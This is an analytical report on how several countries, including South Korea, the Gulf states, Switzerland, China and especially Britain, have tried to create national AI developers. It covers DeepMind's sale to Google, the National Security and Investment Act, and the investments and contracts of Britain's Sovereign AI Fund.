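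MBZUAI, a state-funded university in Abu Dhabi, released a reasoning model called K2 Think in September 2025. It built the model on Alibaba's Qwen, so K2 Think would have failed South Korea's originality rule. In December, MBZUAI released K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model that it trained from scratch. Before K2 Think, it had helped train other models from scratch, including the Arabic and English model Jais in 2023, so it probably used Qwen's weights to save time and money.

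Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority developed several versions of ALLaM, a model for Arabic and English, with up to 70 billion parameters. Most of them also started from existing weights, in this case those of Meta's Llama 2. Humain, a company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, took over the work in 2025 and launched a chatbot based on a 34-billion-parameter version. Humain has customers, so it is closer to a state-owned champion than to a laboratory.

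Neither Saudi Arabia nor the UAE has published a full budget for its models. Both are spending far more on data centres, and they need American permission to import the chips. In November 2025 the United States authorised sales of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to Humain and G42, the UAE's main AI company. Owning a developer therefore gives the Gulf governments control over its model but not over the hardware they need for the next one.

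### Switzerland's public model

Switzerland went furthest in treating a model as a public good. The federal universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text) from more than 1,000 languages.

The Swiss team published its model's finished parameters along with its training code, intermediate checkpoints and the means to reconstruct its training data. Open-weight developers usually publish little beyond the parameters. The team excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, including pages it had collected before the owners objected. Anyone can use the model commercially, and a hospital or regulator can investigate what went into it.

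The larger version needed about 6 million GPU hours on Alps, a supercomputer that Switzerland already had. The wider Swiss AI Initiative received 20 million Swiss francs from the federal universities' governing body, as well as computing time. That is very little money by industry standards, though it excludes the cost of the supercomputer.

Apertus was roughly level with the same-sized version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released more than a year earlier. It was further behind on mathematics and programming, where the leading developers had made great progress by training models to reason at length. Paying for successors is a bigger difficulty, because a free model brings in no revenue and every new version needs another allocation of public computing time.

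### China's national team

China's government chose companies early. In November 2017 the science ministry gave Baidu responsibility for autonomous driving, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. In 2018 it added SenseTime, a computer vision company, and in 2019 it added ten more. The press called them the national team. The title brought prestige and better access to public projects, and in return the companies were supposed to build platforms that others could use.

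Local governments have been at least as important. Chinese cities and provinces run investment funds that compete to attract promising companies. For example, funds linked to Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu all announced investments in Zhipu in March 2025. Because a start-up has several possible state investors, one official's bad judgement is less likely to put it out of business.

DeepSeek couldn't have been on the national list, since Liang Wenfeng founded it only in 2023. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, supplied its money and many of its chips. In January 2025, months after OpenAI's o1 first appeared, DeepSeek released R1, which came close to o1 on mathematics and programming. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for R1's underlying model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and the purchase of chips.

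None of the ministry's first four assignments in 2017 was to build general language models. The ministry assigned companies to the applications that looked important at the time. Officials couldn't reasonably have predicted how important language models would become, because researchers had published the transformer design only five months before the first list.

Alibaba, which was on the list, did go on to make Qwen, which developers around the world, including Naver and MBZUAI, use as a starting point. But Alibaba already had a large cloud business and plenty of money, so its place on the list probably explains little of Qwen's success. DeepSeek's rise is also a poor argument for leaving everything to the market, because hundreds of other Chinese developers entered around the same time and most have had little influence. The more useful lesson is that China's early choices didn't stop a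 newcomer from hiring good graduates, buying chips and overtaking the companies on the list.

### Which method works best?

| Country | How developers are chosen | How they lose support | Who may use the models | Distance from the best models at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Open contest with scored rounds | Elimination about every six months | Anyone, under each team's licence | Motif 3 was tenth worldwide in August 2026; the remaining teams scored 10 to 16 points less |
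| India | Officials select from applications | Award ends | Varies by developer; Sarvam published its weights | Sarvam compared its 2026 model with a Chinese one a year older |
| Japan | Repeated funding rounds | Failure to win a place in the next round | Varies by developer | LLM-jp-3 beat an American model two years older |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | State picks its own institutions | No set procedure | Mostly open weights, with some licence limits | Falcon 180B was behind a model six months older; later Falcons were much smaller |
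| Switzerland | Public universities do the work | Computing time isn't renewed | Anyone, with data and code also open | Level with an American open model over a year older |
| China | National list, plus many local funds | No set procedure nationally | Varies; DeepSeek and Qwen publish weights | DeepSeek's R1 was a few months behind |

South Korea's contest has produced the best result outside China. By August 2026, no model from India, Japan, the Gulf or Switzerland had ranked as high as Motif 3. The result fits the finding by Aghion and colleagues that support works better when a state spreads it among rivals. But South Korea started with unusually strong technology companies, so another country that copied the contest shouldn't expect the same outcome.

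The Korean contest was much better at finding Motif than at deciding what to do with it. Motif entered only because the ministry disqualified Naver and needed a replacement, and it was eliminated six months later under a scoring formula that reduced its main advantage. Japan's repeated rounds avoid this problem because a developer can miss one round and return for the next. They also spare companies the public stigma of elimination, which Ryu admitted was a drawback of the Korean design.

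Repeated rounds are harder to combine with very large training runs. A state can lend 1,000 chips to each of several teams, but giving 10,000 to each would cost South Korea several times its frontier budget. At that scale a state has to concentrate its money on fewer teams, and it is probably best to choose them after a cheap open contest has shown which teams can train a good model.

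## Why does Britain have no large independent frontier developer?

DeepMind was once the strongest candidate outside the United States and China to become a large independent frontier developer. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014, before most politicians had heard of it. No independent British company has since matched its standing in AI research. The usual explanation is a shortage of money, which accounts for the sale better than for the years since, because France and Canada have attracted less AI investment than Britain and still produced Mistral and Cohere.

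### What Google promised DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind for £400 million, and City AM's *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* reported that the company would stay in London. DeepMind had built a program that taught itself to play Atari games, but it had no revenue and hadn't yet made AlphaGo, which beat a champion Go player in 2016. In his June 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*, the British investor Ian Hogarth estimated that DeepMind would have had to raise close to half a billion dollars in four years to do the same work independently. Hardly anyone was investing that much in companies with nothing to sell, and Hogarth thought selling the company was probably the founders' most ambitious option.

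The founders also won two promises from Google. Transformer quotes Hassabis as saying that the agreement ruled out military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology. Google also agreed to create an ethics and safety board. The Guardian later asked repeatedly about the board, but DeepMind wouldn't say who sat on it or whether it had officially met. In 2024, TIME reported that staff had written to DeepMind's leaders asking them to cut off military users and had received no meaningful response. Google has since signed a deal with the Pentagon, and Transformer published an account by an employee who resigned over it.

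The British government had asked for nothing in 2014 and wasn't a party to the agreement, so it had no standing to object when Google changed course.

DeepMind's managers spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* cites a 2021 Wall Street Journal report that Google had called off the talks. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 to become chairman. His successor as head of the unit, Koray Kavukcuoglu, answers to Google's chief executive in California, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

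Britain still benefits a great deal from DeepMind, which employs many researchers in London who pay British taxes and train younger colleagues. Its work on protein structures won Hassabis and John Jumper a Nobel prize in 2024. Wendy Hall's *Maintaining the UK's lead in AI technology* cites DeepMind as an example of how British AI companies often keep their staff in the country after foreign companies buy them. But Google decides what DeepMind builds, who may use it and where the profits go.

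DeepMind took years to make those profits. It lost £477 million in 2019 alone, and Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. An independent DeepMind would have needed someone else to cover those losses and would have had to pay for the computing power that Google supplied. OpenAI, which began as an independent non-profit, turned to Microsoft for $1 billion in 2019 for much the same reason.

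### Hogarth's argument for a British DeepMind

Hogarth's essay predicted that governments would come to see AI as a source of economic and military power, and would then protect their own companies and block foreign takeovers. Only the United States and China had leading AI companies in 2018. Other countries risked becoming dependent on those two, unable even to tax the profits. Hogarth called Britain's DeepMind arguably the most important AI laboratory in the world, and found it hard to believe that the country wouldn't be better off if DeepMind were independent. He asked whether ministers should have blocked the sale, and whether they should now buy the company back.

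Conservative MPs answered Hogarth by bringing up British Leyland, and Labour's leaders seemed to him more interested in nationalising the railways. Hogarth thought nationalism was dangerous and wanted AI to become a global public good in the long run. He thought this was more likely if smaller countries first had something to bargain with.

Hogarth's essay is more convincing about what Britain lost than about how to keep it. Blocking DeepMind's sale to Google would have left the company half a billion dollars short, by his estimate. He guessed that buying it back would cost between $5 billion and $50 billion, and the researchers could then have resigned and returned to Google immediately.

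Ministers probably couldn't have blocked DeepMind's sale in 2014. Outside defence and a few other special cases, they could intervene in a merger on national security grounds only if the target had British turnover above £70 million or the two companies together had at least a quarter of some market. DeepMind had almost no turnover. Parliament also paid little attention to the sale. AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024) finds a mention of it in a general House of Lords debate on research funding, several months after the deal closed.

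Hogarth got a chance to act on these ideas in June 2023, when Rishi Sunak's government made him chair of a new taskforce on foundation models with £100 million to spend. A BT executive had told MPs that February that the country needed a "BritGPT", and the government mentioned sovereign capability when it announced the taskforce. Under Hogarth, though, the taskforce hired researchers to test other companies' models. That November it became the AI Safety Institute, so Britain had a government body for examining frontier models before it had a company that made them. Testing was probably the better use of the £100 million, which wouldn't have gone far in training frontier models.

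### Arm, Graphcore and Stability AI

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, bought the chip designer Arm for about £24 billion in 2016. It made legally binding promises, including one to double Arm's British workforce within five years. The promises expired in September 2021, and six months later Arm announced plans to cut up to 15% of its staff worldwide. SoftBank had agreed to sell Arm to Nvidia for $40 billion, but the companies abandoned the deal in February 2022 after competition regulators objected. Arm listed its shares in New York the following year, although ministers had lobbied for London.

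Arm doesn't train models, so selling it didn't directly deprive Britain of a frontier developer. The sale may have done more harm indirectly, because Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have supplied much of the money behind the American developers, and Britain has no technology company of its own with that much cash.

Graphcore, a Bristol company founded in 2016, designed a processor for machine learning. Hogarth named it among the British start-ups that might soon get a multi-billion-dollar offer from Amazon, Google or Tencent. Investors valued it at about $2.8 billion in 2020, but few customers switched from Nvidia, whose chips came with software that most AI researchers already used. SoftBank bought Graphcore in July 2024, reportedly for about $600 million, which was less than the company had raised. Blocking the sale would have prolonged Graphcore's problems without solving them.

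Kendall, in *24 Months*, an essay she wrote as technology secretary, complains that British technology companies "sold early, moved abroad", or lost to rivals with more support at home. Her model for doing better is Inmos, a chip company that the state backed in the 1970s, and she credits it with giving rise to Graphcore and helping to build Arm. One of Graphcore's founders did work at Inmos, but Arm came mainly from Acorn Computers in Cambridge. Inmos also followed the pattern she complains about. The government sold it to Thorn EMI in 1984, and five years later it passed into French and Italian ownership.

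Stability AI was the closest Britain came to having a developer of its own during the boom that followed ChatGPT. The London company released Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, in August 2022, and raised about $100 million two months later at a valuation of $1 billion. Much of the research behind the model had come from a university group in Munich. Stability spent far more on rented computing than it earned, and its language models never became as popular as its image generator. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned in March 2024, and new investors rescued the company that June. By then, several of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion had left, and they started a successful rival, Black Forest Labs, in Germany.

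### Was it a shortage of money?

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has the latest figures on private investment in AI companies.

| Country | Private AI investment, 2025 | Total, 2013–25 | Newly funded AI companies, 2025 | Independent developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $285.9 billion | $757.3 billion | 1,953 | OpenAI, Anthropic and others |
| Britain | $5.9 billion | $34.1 billion | 172 | None of similar standing |
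| France | $4.4 billion | $15.6 billion | 84 | Mistral |
| Canada | $4.3 billion | $19.6 billion | 79 | Cohere |
| South Korea | $1.8 billion | $10.8 billion | 59 | Upstage, Motif |

American companies received 48.5 times as much investment as British ones, although the American economy is about eight times as large. The United States had about 11 times as many newly funded companies, which means much of the gap comes from the size of the investments. A British founder can usually find a first investor but has more trouble finding one who will put in several hundred million pounds.

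British investors are especially scarce at that stage. Roupakia (2026), in *The Frontier AI Scale-Up Problem*, reports that across all industries, overseas investors led 78% of the deals worth £100 million or more in British university spinouts, the companies that universities create to commercialise their research. A foreign lead investor is a concern if it eventually wants the company to move or sell, but it needn't prevent a champion from forming, since an American firm led Mistral's first round.

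The comparison with America is also partly circular, because a country's investment total is higher if it already has a frontier developer. OpenAI raised $40 billion in one round in 2025, nearly seven times Britain's total for the year. France's total likewise includes Mistral's funding, without which France would be even further behind Britain.

Money explains why DeepMind sold itself in 2014 and why no British company could now match OpenAI's spending, but not why Mistral could raise €105 million in 2023 when no language model company in London raised a similar sum.

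### Computing power and electricity

British governments have been unreliable suppliers of compute. In March 2023 Sunak's government promised about £900 million for an exascale supercomputer, which performs a billion billion calculations a second, and for a separate group of machines for AI research. That October it chose Edinburgh for the exascale machine. Keir Starmer's government dropped the project in August 2024, along with £500 million for AI computing, saying its predecessor had never set the money aside. The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building for the machine. In June 2025 the government revived the project with up to £750 million.

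This was bad for scientists, but it probably isn't why Britain lacks a frontier developer, because universities would have used most of the Edinburgh machine for many kinds of research. Isambard-AI in Bristol, which survived the cuts and opened fully in July 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. A company could train a respectable model on it if it had sole use of the machine for a few months.

Britain's high electricity prices are a smaller obstacle to training than the complaints suggest. Training a model on 20,000 chips for two months, with each chip drawing 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, would use about 40 million kilowatt-hours. At 2023 industrial prices, that electricity would cost about £10 million in Britain (at roughly 26p a kilowatt-hour) and under £3 million in the United States (at 6.5p). Renting the same chips at £2 an hour each would cost around £58 million. The difference in power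 prices is a good reason to put the data centre in Texas, but a London developer can rent chips there too, so expensive power does more to explain why Britain lacks sovereign compute than why it lacks a developer.

### Customers

Weak demand at home is hard to reconcile with Britain's public spending on AI. Stanford HAI counts $1.6 billion of British public contracts for AI between 2013 and 2024, compared with $505 million in Germany and $320 million in France. The American total, which also includes grants, was about $20.4 billion, or 13 times Britain's. The gap in private investment is much larger.

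These contracts cover all kinds of AI, and few could have supported a company training language models before 2023. Their value to British developers also depends on who won them. In 2023 the NHS gave a large data contract to Palantir, an American company. Koopman (2026), in *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*, reported a warning in October that Britain could end up buying AI rather than developing it unless ministers invest urgently in domestic firms. On that view, Britain has plenty of demand for AI, but foreign suppliers meet it. British buyers might well have preferred a domestic supplier if a good one had existed, so weak demand for British models is at least partly a result of the lack of a British developer.

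### Did DeepMind get in the way?

Ross Taylor, who led work on the language model Galactica at Meta, argued in June 2026 that treating DeepMind as a British champion had made it harder to create an independent one. The argument has some merit, because a minister who counted DeepMind as a British success, as Clifford did, had less reason to notice that Britain had no developer of its own. Seena Rejal makes a related complaint in *Where is the UK's Mistral?*, describing a "DeepMind success paradox" in which Britain keeps the talent while the benefits go abroad. Rejal works for a London AI company that competes for that talent.

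DeepMind also makes it harder to start a rival nearby. It pays salaries that a new company can't match, and it has reportedly used contracts that stop some departing researchers from working for a competitor for up to a year. A year is a long time in AI, and California doesn't enforce such clauses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have opened or expanded offices in London, so a researcher who wants to leave Google has several well-paid alternatives to founding a company.

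The counterargument is that a new British developer would need people who have trained large models, and DeepMind has given more people that experience than any other employer in the country. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London, and the Sovereign AI Fund has backed it. Without DeepMind, many of its researchers would have gone to California years earlier.

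Mistral is good evidence that foreign laboratories don't prevent local champions. Its founders had all worked at DeepMind or Meta, and they started their company in Paris, where both laboratories had offices. This example weakens Taylor's point about talent more than the point about political complacency, because French ministers never mistook Meta's Paris office for a French company.

Chance probably mattered too. Perhaps a few dozen people in Europe could have persuaded investors to fund a language model company in early 2023, and the first to try on a large scale happened to be French. The absence of one British company is therefore weak evidence of a deep national failing.

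### Could ministers stop the next sale?

Ministers now have the power to block the sale of an AI company. The National Security and Investment Act 2021, which took full effect in January 2022, lists AI among 17 sensitive sectors. Anyone who wants more than 25% of the shares or votes in a company doing specified kinds of AI work must notify the government and, according to White & Case's *UK FDI*, can't complete the purchase until the government clears it. Ministers can also call in deals that don't require notification, including purchases of intellectual property. They can block a deal, attach conditions or unwind it afterwards, but only to deal with a risk to national security, not to prevent the loss of jobs or future tax revenue.

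Ministers rarely block deals. Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) reports that the government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, called in 60 deals for closer review and issued nine final orders. Eight orders imposed conditions, and the ninth prohibited a joint venture between Versarien, a British materials company, and a Chinese partner. Most of the orders concerned advanced materials and data infrastructure. Two of the nine involved American investors, so buyers from allied countries aren't exempt, though ministers allowed SoftBank to buy Graphcore.

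The government plans to bring data centres into the regime and to narrow the AI category so that companies that only use off-the-shelf AI tools no longer have to notify. The narrower category seems sensible, since using such tools does not make a company a strategic asset.

The power to attach conditions to a takeover is probably the most useful part of the Act for a future case like DeepMind's. With that power in 2014, ministers could have approved Google's takeover on enforceable terms, such as keeping sensitive research in Britain or limiting who could use it. They would have had to justify those terms on security grounds, and Google might have been less willing to pay £400 million.

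Neither the Act nor a golden share stops a foreign company from hiring a firm's research team instead of buying the firm. In July 2025 Google hired key staff from Windsurf, an American start-up that made AI coding tools, and paid $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to some of its technology. If Google did the same in London, ministers could examine the licence but not the hiring.

The Act also cannot provide a British buyer or the money for the next training run. If it had been in force in 2014 and a minister had used it to block Google's purchase of DeepMind, the minister would have had to find close to half a billion dollars for the company by 2018.

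## What is Britain doing to create AI champions?

Britain's main tool for creating AI champions is the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests public money in young British AI companies. Between April and early December 2026, it took stakes in at least seven. Most of these design chips or apply AI to science and defence. Only one, Ineffable Intelligence, is clearly trying to build general-purpose AI, so the fund has done little so far to give Britain an independent frontier developer.

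### From the Action Plan to the Budget

Clifford's Action Plan proposed the unit in January 2025, and ministers allocated up to £500 million to it that June. In November 2025 they appointed James Wise, a venture capitalist, as chair. Kendall launched the fund on 16 April 2026 at the London headquarters of Wayve, a self-driving car company. Computer Weekly's *UK government's £500m sovereign AI fund bids to commercialise research* (2026) describes Wayve as a £6.6 billion British success story. The venue was an awkward choice because Wayve had succeeded without the fund, with $1 billion from Nvidia, SoftBank and Microsoft.

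On 8 June, Keir Starmer's government announced a package for AI chips and computing worth over £1.1 billion, according to its *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026). Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister the following month and immediately broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had created the fund. He merged most of it with the business department and gave digital policy to the culture department, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS* (2026). Ball (2026) wrote that Burnham had scattered responsibility for technology across government and that experts disagreed about whether this was wise (*Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). In September, ministers admitted that parts of the old department had not yet been assigned to another department (Koopman, 2026, *Government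 admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*).

The fund seems to have moved to the Cabinet Office, which has published the fund's announcements since August. But the merged business department leads the government's work on computing efficiency, so different ministers may now be responsible for the fund and for the supercomputers its companies use. The fund kept investing and announced its fifth stake less than two weeks after Burnham's changes.

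John Healey's first Budget, on 28 October, gave the fund another £60 million and extended its remit to "physical and industrial AI", which includes robotics. Koopman (2026) put the whole AI package at more than £700 million in *Budget 2026*. About £480 million of that is for biosecurity, cyber defence, a unit to deal with rogue AI agents and the AI Security Institute. The package was therefore mainly for security, although some of the cyber money will go to British companies.

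The new biosecurity laboratory will also receive up to £200 million of credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is more than three times the fund's £60 million. In the same announcement, Narayan said Britain shouldn't "rely entirely on technology built overseas".

### How the fund invests

The UK Sovereign AI Fund works much like a venture capital firm. It offers market terms to companies at any stage from their first funding round to late growth. It usually invests £1 million to £10 million, though its website also gives £20 million as an upper limit. Investments of that size are too small to make it the main investor in a company that trains frontier models.

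Professional investors choose the companies that Sovereign AI backs. The fund's *Managing Partner* job description makes that person responsible for the investment strategy and for finding, assessing and completing deals, with the aim of helping companies "become AI national champions". This arrangement makes it harder for ministers to reward favourites, but it also makes the fund's choices difficult to judge from outside. The fund doesn't disclose how much it has put into each company because the figures are commercially sensitive, according to DSIT's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*. Private funds often withhold such figures from the public too, but they share them with their own investors. Taxpayers are the investors in this fund, and they can't find out how large a stake they own in each company.

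The fund gets shares in return for its money. It has announced no golden share and no veto over a sale. Five of the companies that received free compute also agreed to a "right of first refusal", according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *UK Launches £500M AI Fund, Backs First 7 Startups*. This gives the fund the first option to invest when the company next raises money. The condition is sensible because taxpayers can share in any gain that the free compute helped to produce, but it doesn't keep the company in Britain.

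The fund defines a British company loosely. A supported company must have its founders, leaders, operating headquarters or a large proportion of its staff in the country, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026). Isomorphic Labs easily qualifies, although Google's parent company set it up. Britain has announced no promises from the companies it backs comparable to those Canada obtained from Cohere, probably because its stakes in them are too small.

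### Compute, datasets and visa costs

Start-ups can apply for up to 1 million GPU hours on public supercomputers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol. At £2 per chip per hour, a full award would be worth about £2 million. Applicants must do substantial AI research in Britain. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* says assessors consider the project's strategic relevance and technical quality, and the company's growth plan and need for the chips.

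By June 2026 the unit had received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI would need almost 17 months to provide that much, even if nobody else used it. The first seven recipients can have received at most 7 million hours between them, about a tenth of the total requested.

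Free compute may be the most useful part of the programme for a young developer, because an award worth £2 million could be a large part of its research budget. Some applicants, though, could have paid for the compute themselves. The government doubled the amount available to start-ups in June, but the application round has since closed.

The fund also runs a grants programme for datasets and automated laboratories that several companies could use. This seems inconsistent with Wise's statement, quoted by Computer Weekly, that the unit is "not a grant-making institution". But a private investor has little reason to pay for a dataset that rivals of the company it backs can also use, so a grant is probably appropriate.

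Its help with visas is more modest than the "fast-tracked visas" advertised on its website. The scheme refunds the cost of bringing researchers to Britain on existing visa routes, including application fees, the health surcharge and any fee for faster processing. A start-up hiring five researchers with families could save tens of thousands of pounds. That would help, but not enough to compete with American salaries.

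### Which companies has Britain backed?

By early December 2026, at least 14 companies had received a stake, compute or a research contract through the programme. Jenkins-Smalley names the six that received compute but no stake at the launch in *Britain bets £500M on its own AI future*. One of them, Cursive, is hard to place in the AI stack, so the table below omits it.

| Layer | Company | What it makes | Public support |
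|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Fractile | Chips for running AI models | Stake, November 2026, in a round of over £500 million |
| Chips | OLIX | Chips for running AI models | Stake, July 2026, in a nine-figure round |
| Cloud software | Callosum | Software that divides AI work among different kinds of chip | Stake and compute, April 2026 |
| Cloud software | Doubleword | Software that makes models cheaper to run | Compute, April 2026; £2 million contract, December 2026 |
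| Models | Ineffable Intelligence | AI that learns from experience | Stake, April 2026 |
| Models | Cosine | AI for programming | Compute, April 2026 |
| Models | Odyssey | Models that generate interactive video | Compute, April 2026 |
| Science applications | Isomorphic Labs | AI for designing drugs | Stake, by May 2026 |
| Science applications | CuspAI | AI for designing materials | Stake, by August 2026 |
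| Science applications | Prima Mente | Models for studying brain disease | Compute, April 2026 |
| Science applications | Twig Bio | Microbes that produce industrial ingredients | Compute, April 2026 |
| Defence applications | Agon | Simulated battlefields for training and testing military AI | Stake, November 2026, in a $70 million round |
| Defence applications | Arondite | Software that connects military systems to AI models | £3.1 million contract, December 2026 |

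The stake entries give the amounts for whole funding rounds, and the state's share of each is secret. The British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank, also invested in Fractile and Ineffable, and a separate government fund for national security technology invested in Agon, so the total public stake in those three companies is larger than the Sovereign AI Fund's.

Ineffable is the only company on the list that clearly aims at general-purpose AI. OpenAI and Anthropic start by training models on human writing, but Ineffable's founder, David Silver, wants systems that learn mainly by trial and error, as DeepMind's game-playing programs did. If this works outside games, Britain could reach the frontier without first matching American spending on language models. If it doesn't, Ineffable may have no model that a ministry or a bank could use in place of an American one.

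Cosine could become a second general-purpose developer through its work on a British model. Odyssey and Prima Mente also train models, but for narrower purposes.

The fund's direction seems deliberate. On its website, it asks for new kinds of model that "don't require hyperscaler budgets" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies) and says Britain "does not need to build every model". This approach is realistic for a fund that makes £10 million investments, but it differs greatly from the government's promise in January 2025 to support national champions at the frontier of AI.

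### The bet on chips

According to the hardware plan, the fund is giving priority to compute, and three of its seven known stakes are in companies that design AI chips or write software for sharing work among chips. Narayan argued for the OLIX investment on the grounds that countries that build chips "will build leverage". If foreign AI companies came to depend on a British chip, Britain could use that dependence to bargain for access to their models.

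This could work, but only if OLIX and Fractile win customers from Nvidia, which Graphcore failed to do, and stay under British control, unlike Arm. Even then, a foreign government could interrupt their supply, because they don't own the advanced factories needed to make the chips they design. The Cabinet Office says that 5% of a trillion-dollar chip market would bring Britain $50 billion, but it doesn't explain in the announcement why Britain should expect to get 5%.

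The timing is better than it was for Graphcore. Developers now spend heavily on inference, and a chip that only runs finished models can be simpler than one that also trains them. Private investors evidently agree. Fractile raised £165 million in May 2026 and over £500 million in November, and OLIX had raised $220 million earlier in the year. With that much private money available, it isn't clear that either company needed state funding.

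### The state as a customer

The government also wants to buy what these companies make. In November 2025 it announced an advance market commitment of £100 million for British AI chips, which TechRepublic's *UK Budget 2025* describes as a way to give domestic hardware companies a commercial foothold. In its June 2026 plan, the government raised this to £150 million for new inference chips, to be awarded that summer. Another £250 million is to follow for other specialised hardware. All of these chips will go into a new £750 million public supercomputer that combines several types of processor.

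For a company valued at over £5 billion, the revenue from a £150 million order would matter less than the chance to show other buyers how well its chips perform in real research. The state has now invested in two companies that make the kind of chip it has promised to buy, so it will have to show that it chose the supplier on performance.

A separate research procurement scheme buys AI for public services. The UK government opened it on 31 August 2026 with up to £100 million, and by December the total was £180 million. The first competitions were for ways to make the NHS more productive with AI, connect AI to military systems, use public computers more efficiently and manage the risks of AI agents. The scheme is for products that are past early research but still need testing in real conditions. Companies keep the intellectual property and can receive some of the money in advance. Fund staff,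 government departments and outside experts assess the bids together.

The British competitions describe a problem and mostly let companies decide how to solve it. This is a good design by the standard of the US Air Force study by Howell and colleagues, which found that small firms innovated more when they could propose their own ideas. The scheme was also quick, with the first two contracts announced on 2 December, about three months after the launch. Together they are worth £5.1 million, less than 3% of the scheme's budget.

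Arondite has a £3.1 million contract for software that will let the armed forces change AI models without replacing the systems around them, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). The Royal Navy and some army units already use the company's main product, so the contract extends an existing relationship more than it gives an unknown start-up a first chance.

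Doubleword won £2 million to run open-weight models for the government on British computers over 18 months, in a project it calls His Majesty's Token Service. It aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output. Wraight (2026) reports in *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme* that the company had already tripled efficiency on Isambard-AI by changing only the software. Officials will also use real government work to compare open models with closed ones hosted abroad. This could be more valuable than the contract itself, because it would show how much performance a ministry gives up by avoiding a foreign supplier.

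Both contracts help the government use models made by others, and neither pays for training a general-purpose model. Many of the best open-weight models come from China or the United States. The contracts should make Britain less dependent on any one developer, but they don't reduce its dependence on foreign developers as a group.

The next round opens on 7 December. Whether the scheme creates champions will depend mostly on whether departments place proper orders after these trials, because a £2 million test alone is not useful to a growing company.

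### How much of the money is new?

The fund's £500 million is easy to count more than once because ministers have announced it repeatedly. They allocated it in June 2025, announced it again in a set of AI plans that November, and included it in a "record package for AI and quantum" in March 2026, as the UK government's *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices* shows. They launched the fund a month later with the same £500 million.

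The June hardware package consists mainly of £750 million for the supercomputer, £150 million from the British Business Bank for a venture fund, £120 million for hardware research and £80 million for skills. These add up to £1.1 billion, so the total apparently excludes the Sovereign AI Fund. At least £100 million of the package was not new, because the chip commitment dated from the previous November. The supercomputer money may also overlap with the more than £1 billion the government set aside for public AI computing in 2025. The British Business Bank's £150 million will go to a fund run by Playground Global, an American firm that is opening a London office to invest it.

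The Treasury and Koopman both put the fund's increase in the Budget at £60 million, but a later Cabinet Office announcement, *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026), puts it at £140 million. The extra £80 million probably reflects the growth of the procurement scheme from £100 million to £180 million.

| Commitment | Headline sum | New when announced? | Known to be spent or contracted by early December 2026 |
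|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI Fund, June 2025 | Up to £500 million | Yes, but repeated in November 2025, March 2026 and April 2026 | Seven stakes, with the sums undisclosed |
| Chip commitment, November 2025 | £100 million, later £150 million | Yes; £50 million added in June 2026 | Award planned for summer 2026 |
| Hardware package, June 2026 | Over £1.1 billion | At least £100 million was old, and possibly much more | No total published |
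| Research procurement scheme, August 2026 | £100 million, later £180 million | Unclear for the first £100 million; the other £80 million was probably new in October 2026 | £5.1 million in two contracts |
| Budget addition to the fund, October 2026 | £60 million, or £140 million in a later announcement | £60 million appears to be new | No total published |

The fund has probably invested only a small part of its money. If all seven stakes were within its usual range, they would total between £7 million and £70 million, or at most 14% of the original £500 million. Venture funds normally invest over several years and keep some money back for their best companies, so a low total isn't a failing in itself. But it means Britain has so far spent much less on champions than the headlines suggest.

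### Calls for more

In September 2026, before the Budget, a group of technology executives asked Burnham and Narayan for at least £20 billion over five years. This could include public investment, purchase guarantees and co-investment (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). The executives want the money to fund British data centres, power and networks that government, defence, universities and important industries could use. They also want financial backing for British-led AI models and a faster way for the state to buy AI for urgent national needs.

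This is about 11 times what Britain has announced for the fund, the hardware package and the procurement scheme, which total roughly £1.8 billion if none of the money overlaps. The comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because a purchase guarantee costs its full value only if the state has to buy.

Several of the signatories would expect to benefit, including BT, which sells network services, and HPE, an American company that built Isambard-AI. PA Consulting, Kainos and Sopra Steria sell technology services to government, and Cosine wants to develop models. The Oxford researchers had independently documented the shortage of computing under British control, but the signatories' commercial interest is a good reason not to treat £20 billion as an estimate of what Britain needs. Several signatories are also foreign, so the British data centres they have in mind might still depend on foreign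 owners and suppliers.

The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister and has no similar commercial interest, urged the government in October 2026 to draw up an AI sovereignty plan (Daws, 2026). It warned that Britain could otherwise become a "high-value AI customer".

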